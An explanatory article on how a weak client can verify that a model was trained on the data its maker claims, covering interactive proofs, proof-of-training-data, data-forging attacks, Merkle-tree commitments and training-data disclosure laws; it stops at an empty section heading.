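# Verifying that a machine learning model was trained on the data its maker claims, when the checker has far less computing power and data

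## Background: a weak client, a powerful trainer and how interactive proofs work

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes largely from data. Its maker runs an algorithm that adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the program until it does well on a large collection of examples. Two models with the same code can behave very differently if their makers used different examples, so anyone who buys, regulates or relies on a model has reason to ask what data went into it. Usually only the maker knows. Verifying the training data means checking the maker's claim instead of trusting it, using a method that the other side has the resources to carry out.

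*Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026), a set of MIT lecture slides, presents the problem as a sale. A seller claims to have collected a lot of good data and trained a good model on it, and asks $1,000,000. The buyer tries the model on some validation examples, finds that it gets 80% of them right, and must decide whether to pay. The buyer can easily measure the model's accuracy, since by a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 random labelled examples are enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. But the buyer still doesn't know whether 80% is good or poor for this task, and knows nothing about the data. Training another model for comparison would take data and machines that the buyer lacks. Shafer therefore sets the condition that "Verification must be cheaper than learning".

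Most users of AI are in the buyer's position. They rely on models from a handful of companies that have enough data, or "so they claim" (Ngo and Kim, 2026, *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*). Regulators and rival states have the same problem with higher stakes. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud wrote *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) with these groups in mind. They point out that testing a finished model from outside has limits, because its maker can hide what it is able to do. An auditor who knew the training data could choose better tests, for instance if the model had learned from texts on writing cyber-exploits. But if nobody checks the maker's list of training data, the list could be false and the audit would be unreliable.

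The trainer is the powerful, untrusted party, also called the prover when it is defending a claim. The client, or verifier, is the weak party. An auditor is a client who acts for others.

### What a training run consists of

Training a neural network starts from a list of numbers, the weights, which the trainer usually sets at random. The trainer then takes a small group of examples, a batch, and computes the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on them. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the loss fastest, so the trainer moves the weights a little the other way:

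W(t+1) = W(t) − η · ∇L(W(t); B(t))

W(t) stands for the weights after t steps, B(t) for the next batch, L for the loss and η for the step size. Practical optimisers add refinements such as momentum, a running average of past gradients, but the update keeps the same basic form. A training run repeats this step many times.

Each training step needs only the current state of the run, one batch and the settings. So the order of the data matters as well as the data themselves, and anyone with a copy of the state at some point in the run can resume the run from there. Trainers already make such copies during large runs. A copy of the weights is called a checkpoint, and the steps between two checkpoints form a segment. Random choices, such as the starting weights and the shuffling of the data, come from a generator that gives the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the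 seed. The data in their order, the settings, the seeds and the checkpoints make up the training transcript, which the trainer can hand over for checking.

With a full transcript, the client could in principle repeat the whole run and compare the final weights. Choi and colleagues reject this because a government that did it routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. The comparison would also fail, because small differences in how hardware rounds and orders its arithmetic mean that two runs rarely end in exactly the same weights. The client therefore has to check much less than the whole run. Choi and colleagues concede that a check using so little computation will almost certainly miss a false claim that differs from the truth in only a few data points.

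### What the client lacks

A client may be as short of examples as of computing power. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model may have a few hundred labelled cases of its own, while the seller has, or says it has, millions. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) treats access to the source of the data as the main resource, and considers the type of access as well as the amount. A trainer may be able to make membership queries, which means choosing an input and finding out its correct label, for example by running an experiment. A client may get only random examples. The paper gives a protocol that lets such a client check a model for one class of functions that nobody could learn without membership queries.

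The trainer may refuse to show its data or weights to anyone, which makes verification harder. Choi and colleagues assume that the trainer can trust the client with everything, and leave confidentiality to later work.

A client who could check the computation perfectly would still not know whether the model is good. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a client who hires a company with a big server farm and data that the client cannot see. A cryptographic protocol for delegated computation could show that the company ran the program it promised to run, but not whether the data were skewed, by malice or by accident. Faithful training on good data can also produce a bad network, for example by getting stuck at a poor local minimum of the loss. Checking that the weights came from the claimed data is therefore separate from checking that the model is about as good as it could be. For the second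 check, Goldwasser and colleagues propose PAC verification, an interactive proof that a model's error is close to the best in a stated class.

### Interactive proofs

An ordinary mathematical proof is a text that a reader can check line by line. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, loosened this notion by letting the reader toss coins and ask questions, with a very small chance that the reader will believe something false. The prover has unlimited computing power, while the reader, called the verifier, has only polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

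One of their examples shows why the verifier tosses coins. The prover claims that a number y is not a square modulo x, meaning that no whole number squared leaves the same remainder as y when divided by x. The verifier picks a random z that shares no factor with x, tosses a coin in secret, and sends either z² or y·z² (modulo x) depending on the result. The prover has to say which one was sent. If y is not a square, then z² is a square and y·z² isn't, so a prover with enough computing power can always tell them apart. If y is a square, both are random squares, so the message doesn't reveal the result of the toss and a lying prover can only guess. It guesses right half the time, so it passes n rounds with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

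The general definition, in the version of the textbook by Thaler (2023), *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, concerns a function f and an input x that both parties know. The prover announces a value y and claims that y = f(x). The parties exchange messages, and the verifier accepts or rejects. An interactive proof has to meet two conditions, with the probabilities running over the verifier's coin tosses:

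- Completeness: if y = f(x) and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − δc.
- Soundness: if y ≠ f(x), the verifier accepts with probability at most δs, whatever strategy the prover uses.

Thaler requires both errors, δc and δs, to be at most 1/3. The exact threshold matters little because repeating the protocol reduces the errors. If an honest prover always passes, the verifier can run the protocol k times with fresh randomness and reject at the first failure, which reduces the soundness error to δs to the power k. Twenty runs reduce an error of 1/3 to about three in ten billion. If an honest prover sometimes fails by chance, the verifier instead takes the majority result and needs more runs to reduce the error as much.

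The verifier has to trust only that its own coin tosses are random and that the prover cannot predict them. It does not need to know or trust anything about the prover's machine. If the prover could predict every question, it could prepare its answers in advance, and the exchange would prove no more than a written statement would.

Because the proof relies on surprise questions, a client cannot convince anyone else by showing a record of the exchange. An outsider cannot tell whether the trainer knew the questions in advance. Ngo and Kim also object that both parties have to be online at the same time, and that each new client may need answers that force the trainer to redo part of a large computation. A company might agree to that once, if at all, and everyone else would then have to trust the one client who took part.

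### Proofs, arguments and commitments

The usual way to avoid these objections is to weaken the soundness condition. An argument is like an interactive proof, except that it has to be sound only against provers with limited computing power, formally those that run in polynomial time, rather than against every prover. "Proofs" of false statements may exist in an argument system, but finding one would require breaking the cryptography it relies on.

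The most important tool here is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, say 256 bits. Changing a single character of the file produces a string that looks unrelated. A hash function is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string, although such pairs must exist because there are more possible files than strings.

A commitment is a short string, usually a hash, that a party hands over to fix data or weights before revealing them or proving something about them. The party cannot swap the contents afterwards without finding a collision. If it mixes a random string into the file before hashing, the commitment also keeps the contents secret.

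The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a typical use, a system called ZkAudit. The provider first commits to its dataset and weights and proves that the weights resulted from training on that dataset. Auditors can later ask for the value of some function of the committed data or weights. The proof is zero-knowledge, a notion also from Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, meaning that the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true.

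Any protocol that depends on collision resistance is an argument. *Training Witnesses* (2026), a scheme for proving which data a trainer used, explicitly assumes that the trainer may control the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage but cannot find hash collisions. A trainer who could find them might commit to one string and later open it as either of two datasets. The assumption seems a small concession for a client facing a real company, because a generic search for a collision in a 256-bit hash takes around 2¹²⁸ evaluations, or 3 × 10³⁸, which is more than a server farm can perform. It would fail only if somebody found a weakness in the hash function used.

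The trainer can often prove its claim without exchanging messages with the client. Under the Fiat–Shamir transformation, which Thaler covers at length, the prover computes the verifier's random questions itself by hashing the messages so far. It cannot control the hash's output, so it still cannot predict the questions in advance. The result is a single certificate that any number of clients can check.

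Choi and colleagues also aim for soundness against any computationally feasible trainer, but their tests are heuristics supported by experiments rather than a soundness theorem. The same is true of much of the practical work on training data, so a paper with "proof" or "verify" in its title may not establish soundness in the sense defined above.

### A worked example: checking a matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in training a neural network is matrix multiplication, and Rūsiņš Freivalds found in 1977 that checking a product is much cheaper than computing it. Suppose the client has two n × n matrices A and B, and the trainer sends a matrix C with the claim that C = AB. The client

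1. draws a vector r of n entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability;
2. computes Br, then A(Br), and separately Cr;
3. accepts if A(Br) = Cr, and otherwise rejects.

A correct C always passes. A wrong C passes only if Dr = 0, where D = AB − C. Since C is wrong, D has some nonzero entry D(i,j). The i-th entry of Dr is D(i,j) · r(j) plus a sum that does not involve r(j). For any fixed values of the other entries of r, changing r(j) from 0 to 1 changes this total by D(i,j), so at most one of the two values can make it zero. Since a coin flip determines r(j), the check detects the error with probability at least 1/2.

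A small example shows that a single check cannot, in general, guarantee more than a 1/2 chance of catching an error. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the trainer sends C with 51 in place of 50. With r = (0, 1), the client gets A(Br) = (22, 50) and Cr = (22, 51), so it rejects C. With r = (1, 1), it gets (41, 93) and (41, 94) and rejects C again. With r = (1, 0) or (0, 0), the false entry is multiplied by 0, so the client accepts C. The client therefore catches the error with two of the four possible vectors.

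A wrong C passes twenty independent trials with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. Each trial takes three matrix-vector products, or 3n² multiplications. For n = 10,000, all twenty trials take 6 × 10⁹ multiplications, while computing AB by the schoolbook method takes 10¹², more than 160 times as many. For very large n, the check is also faster than the fastest known method of multiplying matrices, which takes about n to the power 9/4 operations, compared with about n² for the check. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a proof, released by OpenAI in November 2026, that the exponent is exactly 9/4. If the proof is correct, no future method could multiply matrices in about n² operations.

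Thaler describes a variant that needs only one trial. The client does all arithmetic modulo a prime p and uses the vector (1, r, r², …, rⁿ⁻¹), where r is a random number below p. A wrong C then passes with probability at most (n − 1)/p, which is below 10⁻¹⁴ for n = 10,000 and a prime near 2⁶¹.

In either version, the trainer has to commit to its answer before the client draws r. If the trainer knew before sending C that the client would use r = (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column.

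This check is not enough to verify a whole training run, for two reasons. First, a run is a long chain of matrix products, each depending on the ones before, so to check them one by one the client would have to receive and read every intermediate matrix. Protocols built on sum-check, an interactive proof for large sums, avoid most of that reading.

The other is rounding. Computers train networks with floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits, so A(Br) and Cr will usually differ a little even when the trainer is honest. The client therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest trainer can use that tolerance to hide errors. Over many rounds, an adaptive prover can gradually shrink its error without ever satisfying an exact equation. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, handle this with two thresholds.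 The verifier must accept an honest prover whose output is within the smaller threshold of the exact value, and must reject, with high probability, any output that is off by more than the larger one. Their protocol does this for layered arithmetic circuits, which are computations where every layer adds or multiplies values from the layer before. It works backwards from the input to set the tolerance for each step. For circuits with a sufficiently regular description, the verifier's work grows roughly in proportion to the size of the input and only polynomially with the depth, even though both parties round throughout.

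## What "consistent with the training data" can mean

A seller who tells a hospital that a diagnostic model is "consistent with its training data" could mean several things. Suppose the seller hands over the model's weights and a list D of 200,000 chest scans. The hospital may want to check any of five claims:

1. The training claim: these weights are the output of the stated algorithm, with the stated settings, on D.
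2. The record claim: the seller used a particular scan in training, or did not use it.
3. The dataset claim: D has a stated property, such as containing no scans of children, or comes from a stated source, such as a random sample of the patients of twenty named hospitals.
4. The quality claim: for patients from that source, the model's error is close to the lowest that any model of its class could reach.
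5. The deployment claim: the model that answers the hospital's queries is the one that passed the checks.

Settling the training claim can also settle other claims about the data. If the seller trained on exactly D, the hospital can search D for a particular scan and count the scans of children. But a low-compute check of a training run can miss small differences between D and the data the seller used, and a record claim may concern a single scan. For this reason, the method of Choi and colleagues cannot yet detect copyright violations.

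The dataset claim is harder to check when it concerns where the data came from. Anyone who reads D can see whether it contains children's scans, but whether D is a random sample of certain patients depends on how the seller collected it. D may look normal even if someone removed the difficult cases, so the hospital needs some scans of its own from the same source to detect the removal.

For the quality claim, Goldwasser and colleagues call a model h "ε-good" if

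L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε

Here L(h) is the probability that h mislabels a random case, H is a class of models, and L(H) is the lowest error that models in the class can approach. Like the buyer in Shafer's example, the hospital can easily estimate L(h) but not L(H).

### Honest training on bad data, and the reverse

If a company faithfully runs the promised algorithm on skewed data, as in the server-farm case of Goldwasser and colleagues, its claim about training is true but its claim about the model's quality can be false. The reverse happens when a company trains a good model on data it didn't declare.

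A model that predicts the same number w for everybody can illustrate both cases. The trainer fits w by least squares, choosing the value that minimizes the sum of squared errors on the data. That value is the average of the data. If the population average is 5, the expected squared error of w is (w − 5)² more than that of the best possible model.

One trainer fits a model to the data {1, 3}, gets w = 2, and truthfully tells the client which data it used. The model's error is 9 above the minimum. Another trainer fits {4, 6}, gets w = 5, and tells the client that the data were {1, 3}. This claim is false, although the model has the minimum error. The client can refute the claim by averaging 1 and 3, but the same check on a large network would require repeating the training run.

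A client who cares only about accuracy might accept the second model, but a regulator might object if the undeclared data were stolen medical records. The check protects neither of them if the trainer swaps the model afterward, because the deployment claim can be false even when all the others are true.

### The definition of proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues give the training claim a formal version. Let D\* be the data that the trainer really used, as an ordered list, and let M\* be everything else needed to reproduce the run, including the algorithm, the settings and the random seeds. The trainer follows a procedure P, which produces the final weights W\* and a witness J\*, meaning supporting evidence about the computation. In practice the witness is the series of checkpoints. The client runs a test V, with some randomness of its own. The pair P and V is a valid proof-of-training-data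 protocol if it meets two requirements:

- When the trainer honestly reports D\*, M\* and J\*, V accepts them with W\* with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
- When a trainer with any feasible amount of computing power instead reports some D, M and J with D ≠ D\*, V rejects them with W\* with probability at least 1 − δ₂.

Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below 1/2. The two conditions are completeness and soundness again, except that soundness only has to hold against feasible trainers, as in an argument system.

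The weights, W\*, are the same in both requirements. A dishonest trainer already has W\* and may use the true data, settings and checkpoints to invent a false account of how it was trained. The definition covers only lies about the data, so a trainer who reports the right data but the wrong step size does not violate it. Shavit had earlier posed a stricter problem, "Proof-of-Training-Transcript", which also requires the client to verify the settings.

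Read literally, D ≠ D\* includes a change to a single example, which is too much to ask of a cheap check. Choi and colleagues therefore list weaker goals, depending on what the client is worried about. If the trainer declares n examples, the client might want to detect

- another kn examples from a forbidden source;
- a total of more than kn examples, for some k above 1, when the rules depend on how much computing went into the model;
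- a total of fewer than cn examples, for some c below 1, when the trainer may have skipped work that it promised to do;
- a start from the weights of an earlier model, which would bring in that model's data and computing undeclared.

A protocol may do well on one of these goals and badly on another. A trainer might leave data out to save money or hide extra data to avoid scrutiny, and these leave different traces in the record.

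Choi and colleagues split the definition into two conditions. Uniqueness means that the trainer cannot find a second dataset that would produce W\* through honest training, even given a lot of time. Faithfulness means that the client can detect checkpoints that could not have come from real training on the data. Repeating some of the training steps tests faithfulness, because invented checkpoints don't follow from one another. It cannot test uniqueness, because if training on a second dataset also produces W\*, every repeated step will match the reported checkpoints. To ensure uniqueness, the protocol has to restrict in advance which training runs count as valid.

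Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 for disputes about who owns a model, is an older and weaker requirement. The party claiming ownership shows a training transcript that could have produced the weights, and the protocol only has to resist forgeries that take less computation than the original training. This is enough for ownership disputes, because a thief who needs more computation than that might as well train a new model. But a trainer that wants to hide illegal data already has the model, and may be willing to use the computation of ten more training runs to conceal where it came from. A protocol that allows such a forgery can still be a valid proof-of-learning, but not a valid proof-of-training-data. Any valid proof-of-training-data protocol also serves as proof-of-learning.

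### Different data, same weights

Uniqueness is a real restriction, because different datasets can produce the same weights. Fitting the one-number model to either {1, 3} or {2, 2} gives 2, so a client who sees only the weight cannot tell whether the trainer used a record with the value 3.

Checkpoints don't necessarily show which dataset was used. Suppose each gradient descent step moves w halfway to the average of the current batch. If each batch is the whole dataset, that average is 2 for both datasets, so training on either one from the same starting w gives the same checkpoint at every step.

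Smaller batches distinguish {1, 3} from {2, 2}. With one record per batch and a start at w = 0, training on 1 and then 3 gives the weights 0, 0.5, 1.75, while training on {2, 2} gives 0, 1, 1.5. But a trainer who may choose the starting weight can make both runs end at 1.75, because {2, 2} with a start at w = 1 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75. Both runs are genuine, and a client who repeated every step of either would find nothing wrong. A protocol can remove this choice by deriving the seed for the starting weights and the data order from the data themselves.

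Choi and colleagues note that controlling the starting weights doesn't help with linear models that can fit their data exactly. Training these models leads to nearly the same weights from any start, so a trainer can easily construct altered datasets that produce nearly the same model. Large neural networks usually end up with different weights from different starts. Choi and colleagues therefore argue informally that searching for a random start that leads to chosen weights would be infeasible, but they have no proof and give a network with degenerate data as a counterexample.

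Researchers disagree about whether a trainer could exploit the ambiguity in practice by "forging" a dataset, which means presenting other data as the source of an existing network. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, conclude that a model's owner can plausibly deny having used a given record. They produced training logs that omitted the record for at least 98.8% of the examples in MNIST (handwritten digits) and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They could not do this for outliers, records unlike the rest of the data, and they proved a version of this limit for linear models.

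The forged logs match the real checkpoints only approximately, so a client must decide how much error to tolerate. Honest re-runs also differ slightly from the original. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured these differences for several types of network on tables, images and text, and found that the errors left by existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger. A client who sets the tolerance no higher than the differences seen in honest re-runs would therefore detect these forgeries. Baluta and colleagues had argued for accepting no error at all, since floating-point operations are deterministic. Suliman and colleagues reply that this is workable only when the client has the original hardware and software.

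An exact forgery would pass even under that rule. Suliman and colleagues find that infinitely many batches may produce the same gradient, but that nearly all the difficulty is in finding one made of valid examples, with pixel values between 0 and 255 and proper labels. They conjecture that finding such a batch may be computationally infeasible even for simple models such as logistic regression.

Their measurements are good evidence against the forgeries that existed at the time, but they help only a client who has the training record and can repeat steps from it, not one who has only the finished weights. The measurements also don't rule out a better forgery, since the only argument against exact forgeries is the conjecture.

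### Who needs which claim

A buyer like the hospital mostly needs the quality claim. A company may instead pay a provider to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on the company's own examples. The company knows the data because it supplied them, and it often knows the starting weights too. It wants to know whether the provider used all the examples or stopped early and kept the money it saved, and whether the provider also trained on other data.

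Scientific papers make similar claims when their result is a trained model or another analysis of data. Readers can check such a result by repeating the study, but few can afford to. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that papers include a proof of their results, which others could check using a small number of samples. Reviewers could draw the samples during peer review or take them from existing repositories. The proof would address the quality of the finding, but a reader who suspected that the researchers had dropped inconvenient data would still want the dataset checked.

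Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries. It covers general information about the provider and model, a list of data sources by type (public, private, scraped, user and synthetic data), and an account of how the provider processed the data. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), the duty applies from 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office enforces it from 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 for models that were on the market before the duty began. By 12 January 2026, before enforcement began, an exhaustive search by Blankvoort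 and colleagues had found only five summaries, none from a major provider.

California's law AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* lists twelve items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (which can be a general range), the dates of collection, and whether the data include personal information or synthetic data. Developers must also state whether any of the data are under copyright, trademark or patent, or whether all the data are in the public domain. The law exempts systems whose only purpose is security or the operation of aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. According to the National Law Review, the law's definition of "train" includes testing, validating and fine-tuning,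 so the summary must also cover data that never changed the weights.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is challenging the law as compelled speech and a taking of trade secrets. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that a district judge refused to block it in March 2026 and that an appeals court heard the case on 18 November. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the duty remains in force. Popular AI also notes that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works, so an illustrator could learn which broad sources a developer used and still not know whether a particular drawing was among them.

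Summaries this general cannot support a training claim, because they don't define a dataset that anyone could train on again. They do contain dataset claims, which an auditor with access to the data could test. If 1% of the records contained personal information that the developer had denied using, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The sample would almost certainly miss a handful of such records among a billion. The auditor would also be sampling from whatever list the developer provided, and would have to check the training claim to know that the model came from that list.

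| Client | Claim to check | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Company paying for fine-tuning on its own data | Training: the weights come from all of that data and nothing else | Repeating randomly chosen training steps, or a cryptographic proof of the whole run |
| Illustrator or patient | Record: the trainer used, or did not use, one drawing or scan | Searching a verified data list, or testing what the model remembers of the record |
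| Regulator | Dataset: the data have the properties in the published summary | Random samples from a committed dataset, plus a check of the training run |
| Hospital or journal reviewer | Quality: the error is close to the best in the class | PAC verification with a small number of fresh cases |
| User of an online service | Deployment: the answers come from the certified model | Proofs or spot checks against the committed weights |

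## Committing to the data, its order and the starting weights

A trainer that already has the final weights W\* can invent a false training history that ends at them, unless it had to commit to parts of the run before training began. The simplest forgery is to claim that the run started at W\*. Choi and colleagues describe two subtler attacks from the literature on proof-of-learning. In an initialization attack, the trainer picks starting weights close to W\* and claims they are random. Statistical tests of randomness are too loose to rule this out. In the other attack, a trainer that knows the current weights adds noise to examples, invents new ones or rearranges real ones so that the next update moves the weights towards W\*.

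Choi and colleagues block both attacks by making the starting weights and the data order depend on the data, so the trainer has to settle on a dataset before it can find out either.

### Deriving the seed from the data

In their scheme, the trainer

1. computes a hash H(d) of every data point d;
2. joins these hashes end to end, adds a 32-bit number r of its own choice, and hashes the result to get the seed, s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r), where ∘ means joining two strings;
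3. feeds s to a public pseudorandom generator, which produces the starting weights;
4. feeds s to another public generator, which shuffles the data into their training order, and keeps the last few points out of training as a validation set.

The client can later repeat these steps from the dataset, or from its hashes alone, and reject the transcript if the starting weights differ from the reported ones. A checkpoint does not list the data that produced it, so the client checks the order by testing statistically whether each checkpoint fits the data assigned to its segment better than it fits other training data. This test can only show which segment a data point was used in, so the trainer has to save at least two checkpoints in each pass through the data.

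Changing a single bit of one document changes that document's hash, and therefore the seed and everything derived from it, including the data order. The new order looks random compared with the old one. The main experiment of Choi and colleagues divided the training of GPT-2 (124 million weights) into 18 segments. After a one-bit change, only about one data point in 18 would fall in its old segment, so the real checkpoints would not match the new order.

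The same dependence defeats invented data. To design a batch that pushes the weights towards W\*, the trainer has to know the weights at that moment of the run. But adding the batch to the dataset changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order, so the weights at that moment are no longer the ones the batch was designed for. Choi and colleagues concede that someone might design examples that push towards W\* from almost any weights, although they know of no way to do it. They also model the hash function as a random oracle, an idealised function whose outputs are independent random strings, which no real hash function fully achieves.

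The number r lets honest trainers repeat an experiment with different seeds, as they often do. It also gives a dishonest trainer about 4.3 billion tries, and more if it makes trivial edits to the data, such as adding a space to a document. This matters only when there are few possibilities to search. Twelve documents have 479 million possible orders, so a trainer with 4.3 billion seeds could get almost any order it wanted. For a thousand documents, the number of orders has 2,568 digits, so the trainer could try only a tiny fraction of them.

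Searching for a seed that produces the desired starting weights is just as hopeless for a large network. Even if the trainer only needed each weight to have the right sign, 4.3 billion seeds would be enough to match only about 32 weights. In the earlier one-number model, though, a trainer could easily find a seed that produces the starting value needed for its forgery.

The trainer could use any starting weights from which the false data lead to W\*. Choi and colleagues argue informally that such starts are rare because of a symmetry. Suppose a layer has 100 hidden units. Rearranging the units together with their connections gives a network that computes the same function, and there are about 10¹⁵⁸ possible arrangements. Training from a rearranged start ends at weights rearranged in the same way. The usual random starts are equally likely in every arrangement, so the endpoints are too. If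 these endpoints lie far apart, W\* can be close to only very few of them, and the trainer would have to try an enormous number of seeds. The argument fails if the rearranged endpoints coincide, as when the data drive every weight to zero.

None of this stops a trainer from training ten models with ten seeds and releasing the best one. The trainer's claim about the data would still be true.

The scheme needs the whole dataset before the first training step, so it does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Those attempts depend on the current weights, so they do not exist when the trainer has to compute the seed. This is a serious gap, because makers of language models routinely use reinforcement learning after the initial training. If data arrive in large batches, the trainer can still use the scheme by computing a new seed for each batch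 when it arrives, as long as each batch has too many possible orders to search.

### Merkle trees

To recompute the seed, the client needs either the data or a hash of every data point. The hashes for a billion documents take up 32 gigabytes. Choi and colleagues suggest using a Merkle tree instead, which would let the trainer reveal only the data that the client needs to see.

A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs until one remains. With four documents, the trainer computes their hashes h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, then h₁₂ = H(h₁ ∘ h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃ ∘ h₄), and finally the root, H(h₁₂ ∘ h₃₄), which is the commitment. To show that the third document is in the dataset, the trainer sends the document with h₄ and h₁₂. The client hashes the document to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and checks that the result equals the root. To pass off a different document, the trainer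 would have to find a hash collision.

To prove that a document is one of the n in the dataset, the trainer needs log₂ n hashes (*Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, 2026), so doubling the number of documents adds only one hash. A tree with 30 levels of pairing has room for 2³⁰ documents, or about 1.07 billion, and a proof for one of them takes 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, 960 bytes in all.

The root fixes only what goes into the leaves, the bottom-level hashes. *PrivaDE* (2025), a protocol for data marketplaces, includes each item's position so that the trainer cannot reorder items later. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds each example's source, its licence and a digest of the preprocessing. In the public version of that scheme, the client uses the seed and the step number to work out which examples belong in a batch, and the trainer supplies a Merkle proof for each example. For a dataset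 of a billion documents, the proofs for a batch of 500 would total 480 kilobytes.

A root is also small enough to publish before training. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) suggests publishing it in an append-only log, a public record in which nobody can alter old entries. If someone later changed even one label in the dataset, the dataset would no longer match the published root. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, the model's owner publishes the roots of the starting model and the dataset, along with the training rules, before the provider begins training. The provider and the checkers can then reconstruct the batch schedule.

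A trainer that can choose the starting weights can still cheat, even if it publishes the root early. It could secretly train a model on forbidden data, publish the root of a harmless dataset, and then stage a run that starts close to the secret model's final weights. To prevent this, the trainer can derive the seed for the starting weights from the root, or the client can supply the starting model.

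### A data order that does not depend on the machines

Even an honest trainer may struggle to identify exactly which data went into a given step. Large runs divide each batch among many processors, and ordinary data-loading software produces different batches when the number of processors changes. A client with one machine therefore could not reconstruct the batches used by a large cluster.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, solved this problem for a language model with 1.6 billion weights, which they trained on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They define the data as a single stream before dividing it among processors. The stream depends only on the training seed and the lists of files in the corpus. Three kinds of random generator determine it:

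- one, seeded with the training seed alone, chooses whether the next document comes from the web, code, mathematics or another source;
- one for each source shuffles that source's files, using the training seed, a hash of the source's name and the number of the current pass through the data;
- one for each file shuffles the documents inside it, using the same values and the file's identity.

The software joins the chosen documents, with a separator after each, and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens. Each training step uses a fixed range of consecutive windows. With R processors, window m goes to processor m mod R, the remainder when m is divided by R. Window 1,000 goes to processor 40 with the 48 processors of the actual run, and would go to processor 0 with eight. Changing the number of processors doesn't change a window's contents or the training step that uses it.

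The trainer also saves a small record of its position in the stream: how many documents it has taken from each source, the number of passes, the state of the first generator and any partly filled window. An auditor can use this record to rebuild the data for a step in the middle of the run and repeat that step on a single device. To compare the results bit for bit, the auditor also needs the reproducible arithmetic that Donaghy and colleagues developed.

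Their stream makes the order reproducible but does not tie it to the documents' content. The generators use the names of the sources, not hashes of the text, so rewriting one document would leave the order of the others unchanged, whereas in the scheme of Choi and colleagues it would reshuffle them. A trainer could combine the two ideas by deriving the training seed from a Merkle root of the corpus.

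### Showing that data were in or out

An illustrator may want to know that a model's maker did not use a particular drawing. A Merkle proof shows that an item is in a dataset, but to confirm that an item is missing from an ordinary Merkle tree, the client would have to look at every leaf.

*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at TU Delft, uses a different kind of tree to prove that a record is missing. The tree has a place for every possible hash, and nearly all the places are empty. A party shows the path from the root to the record's place and proves that it is empty, without revealing the other records.

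The thesis considers a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training on stolen customer records. The bank commits to its records and the company commits to its training set. The bank then proves whether each committed training record is also in its own set, and an auditor checks these proofs without seeing either dataset. Each check takes about 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds. In tests on a credit-card dataset, the protocol flagged every record taken from the bank and no others. But it finds only exact copies, because changing one digit of a record gives it a different place in the tree.

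*Training Witnesses* supports both kinds of question for text. An inclusion query asks whether the trainer used a passage, and an exclusion query asks whether the trainer left it out. The trainer's record contains a secure hash of each batch, which fixes the batch but does not help anyone find a sentence inside it. The record therefore also contains a rolling hash of every run of L consecutive tokens:

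F = d(1)·a^(L−1) + d(2)·a^(L−2) + … + d(L) (mod p)

Here d(1) to d(L) are the tokens as numbers, a is a fixed base and p is a large prime. With a = 10 and L = 2, for example, the tokens 3, 1, 4, 1 give the hashes 31, 14 and 41. To check whether the pair (1, 4) occurred, a client searches the record for 14. Updating the hash when the run moves along by one token takes only a few operations, so hashing all the runs takes little computation.

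Two different passages occasionally have the same rolling hash, so a match may be false. But identical passages always have the same hash, so if the search finds no match, the passage is not in the recorded data. A trainer can still avoid a match by altering the text. With L = 32, the setting in the paper's example code, changing one token in every 32 would be enough.

Showing that a trainer did not use a passage is harder than showing that it did. One genuine entry in the training record is enough to show use, but ruling it out requires evidence that the record covers every training step and that no training took place outside it. *Training Witnesses* links each entry to the previous one by a hash and re-runs a random sample of steps to check them.

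The paper's protocol protects against false claims that data was excluded only in a fully open setting, where the client has both the model and the training data. Even then, the protection does not cover the starting weights. To allow for fine-tuning, the protocol accepts an already trained model as the starting point, and the client has to inspect that model separately. If the earlier training included the illustrator's drawing, even a perfect record of the fine-tuning would not show that.

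### What a commitment leaves open

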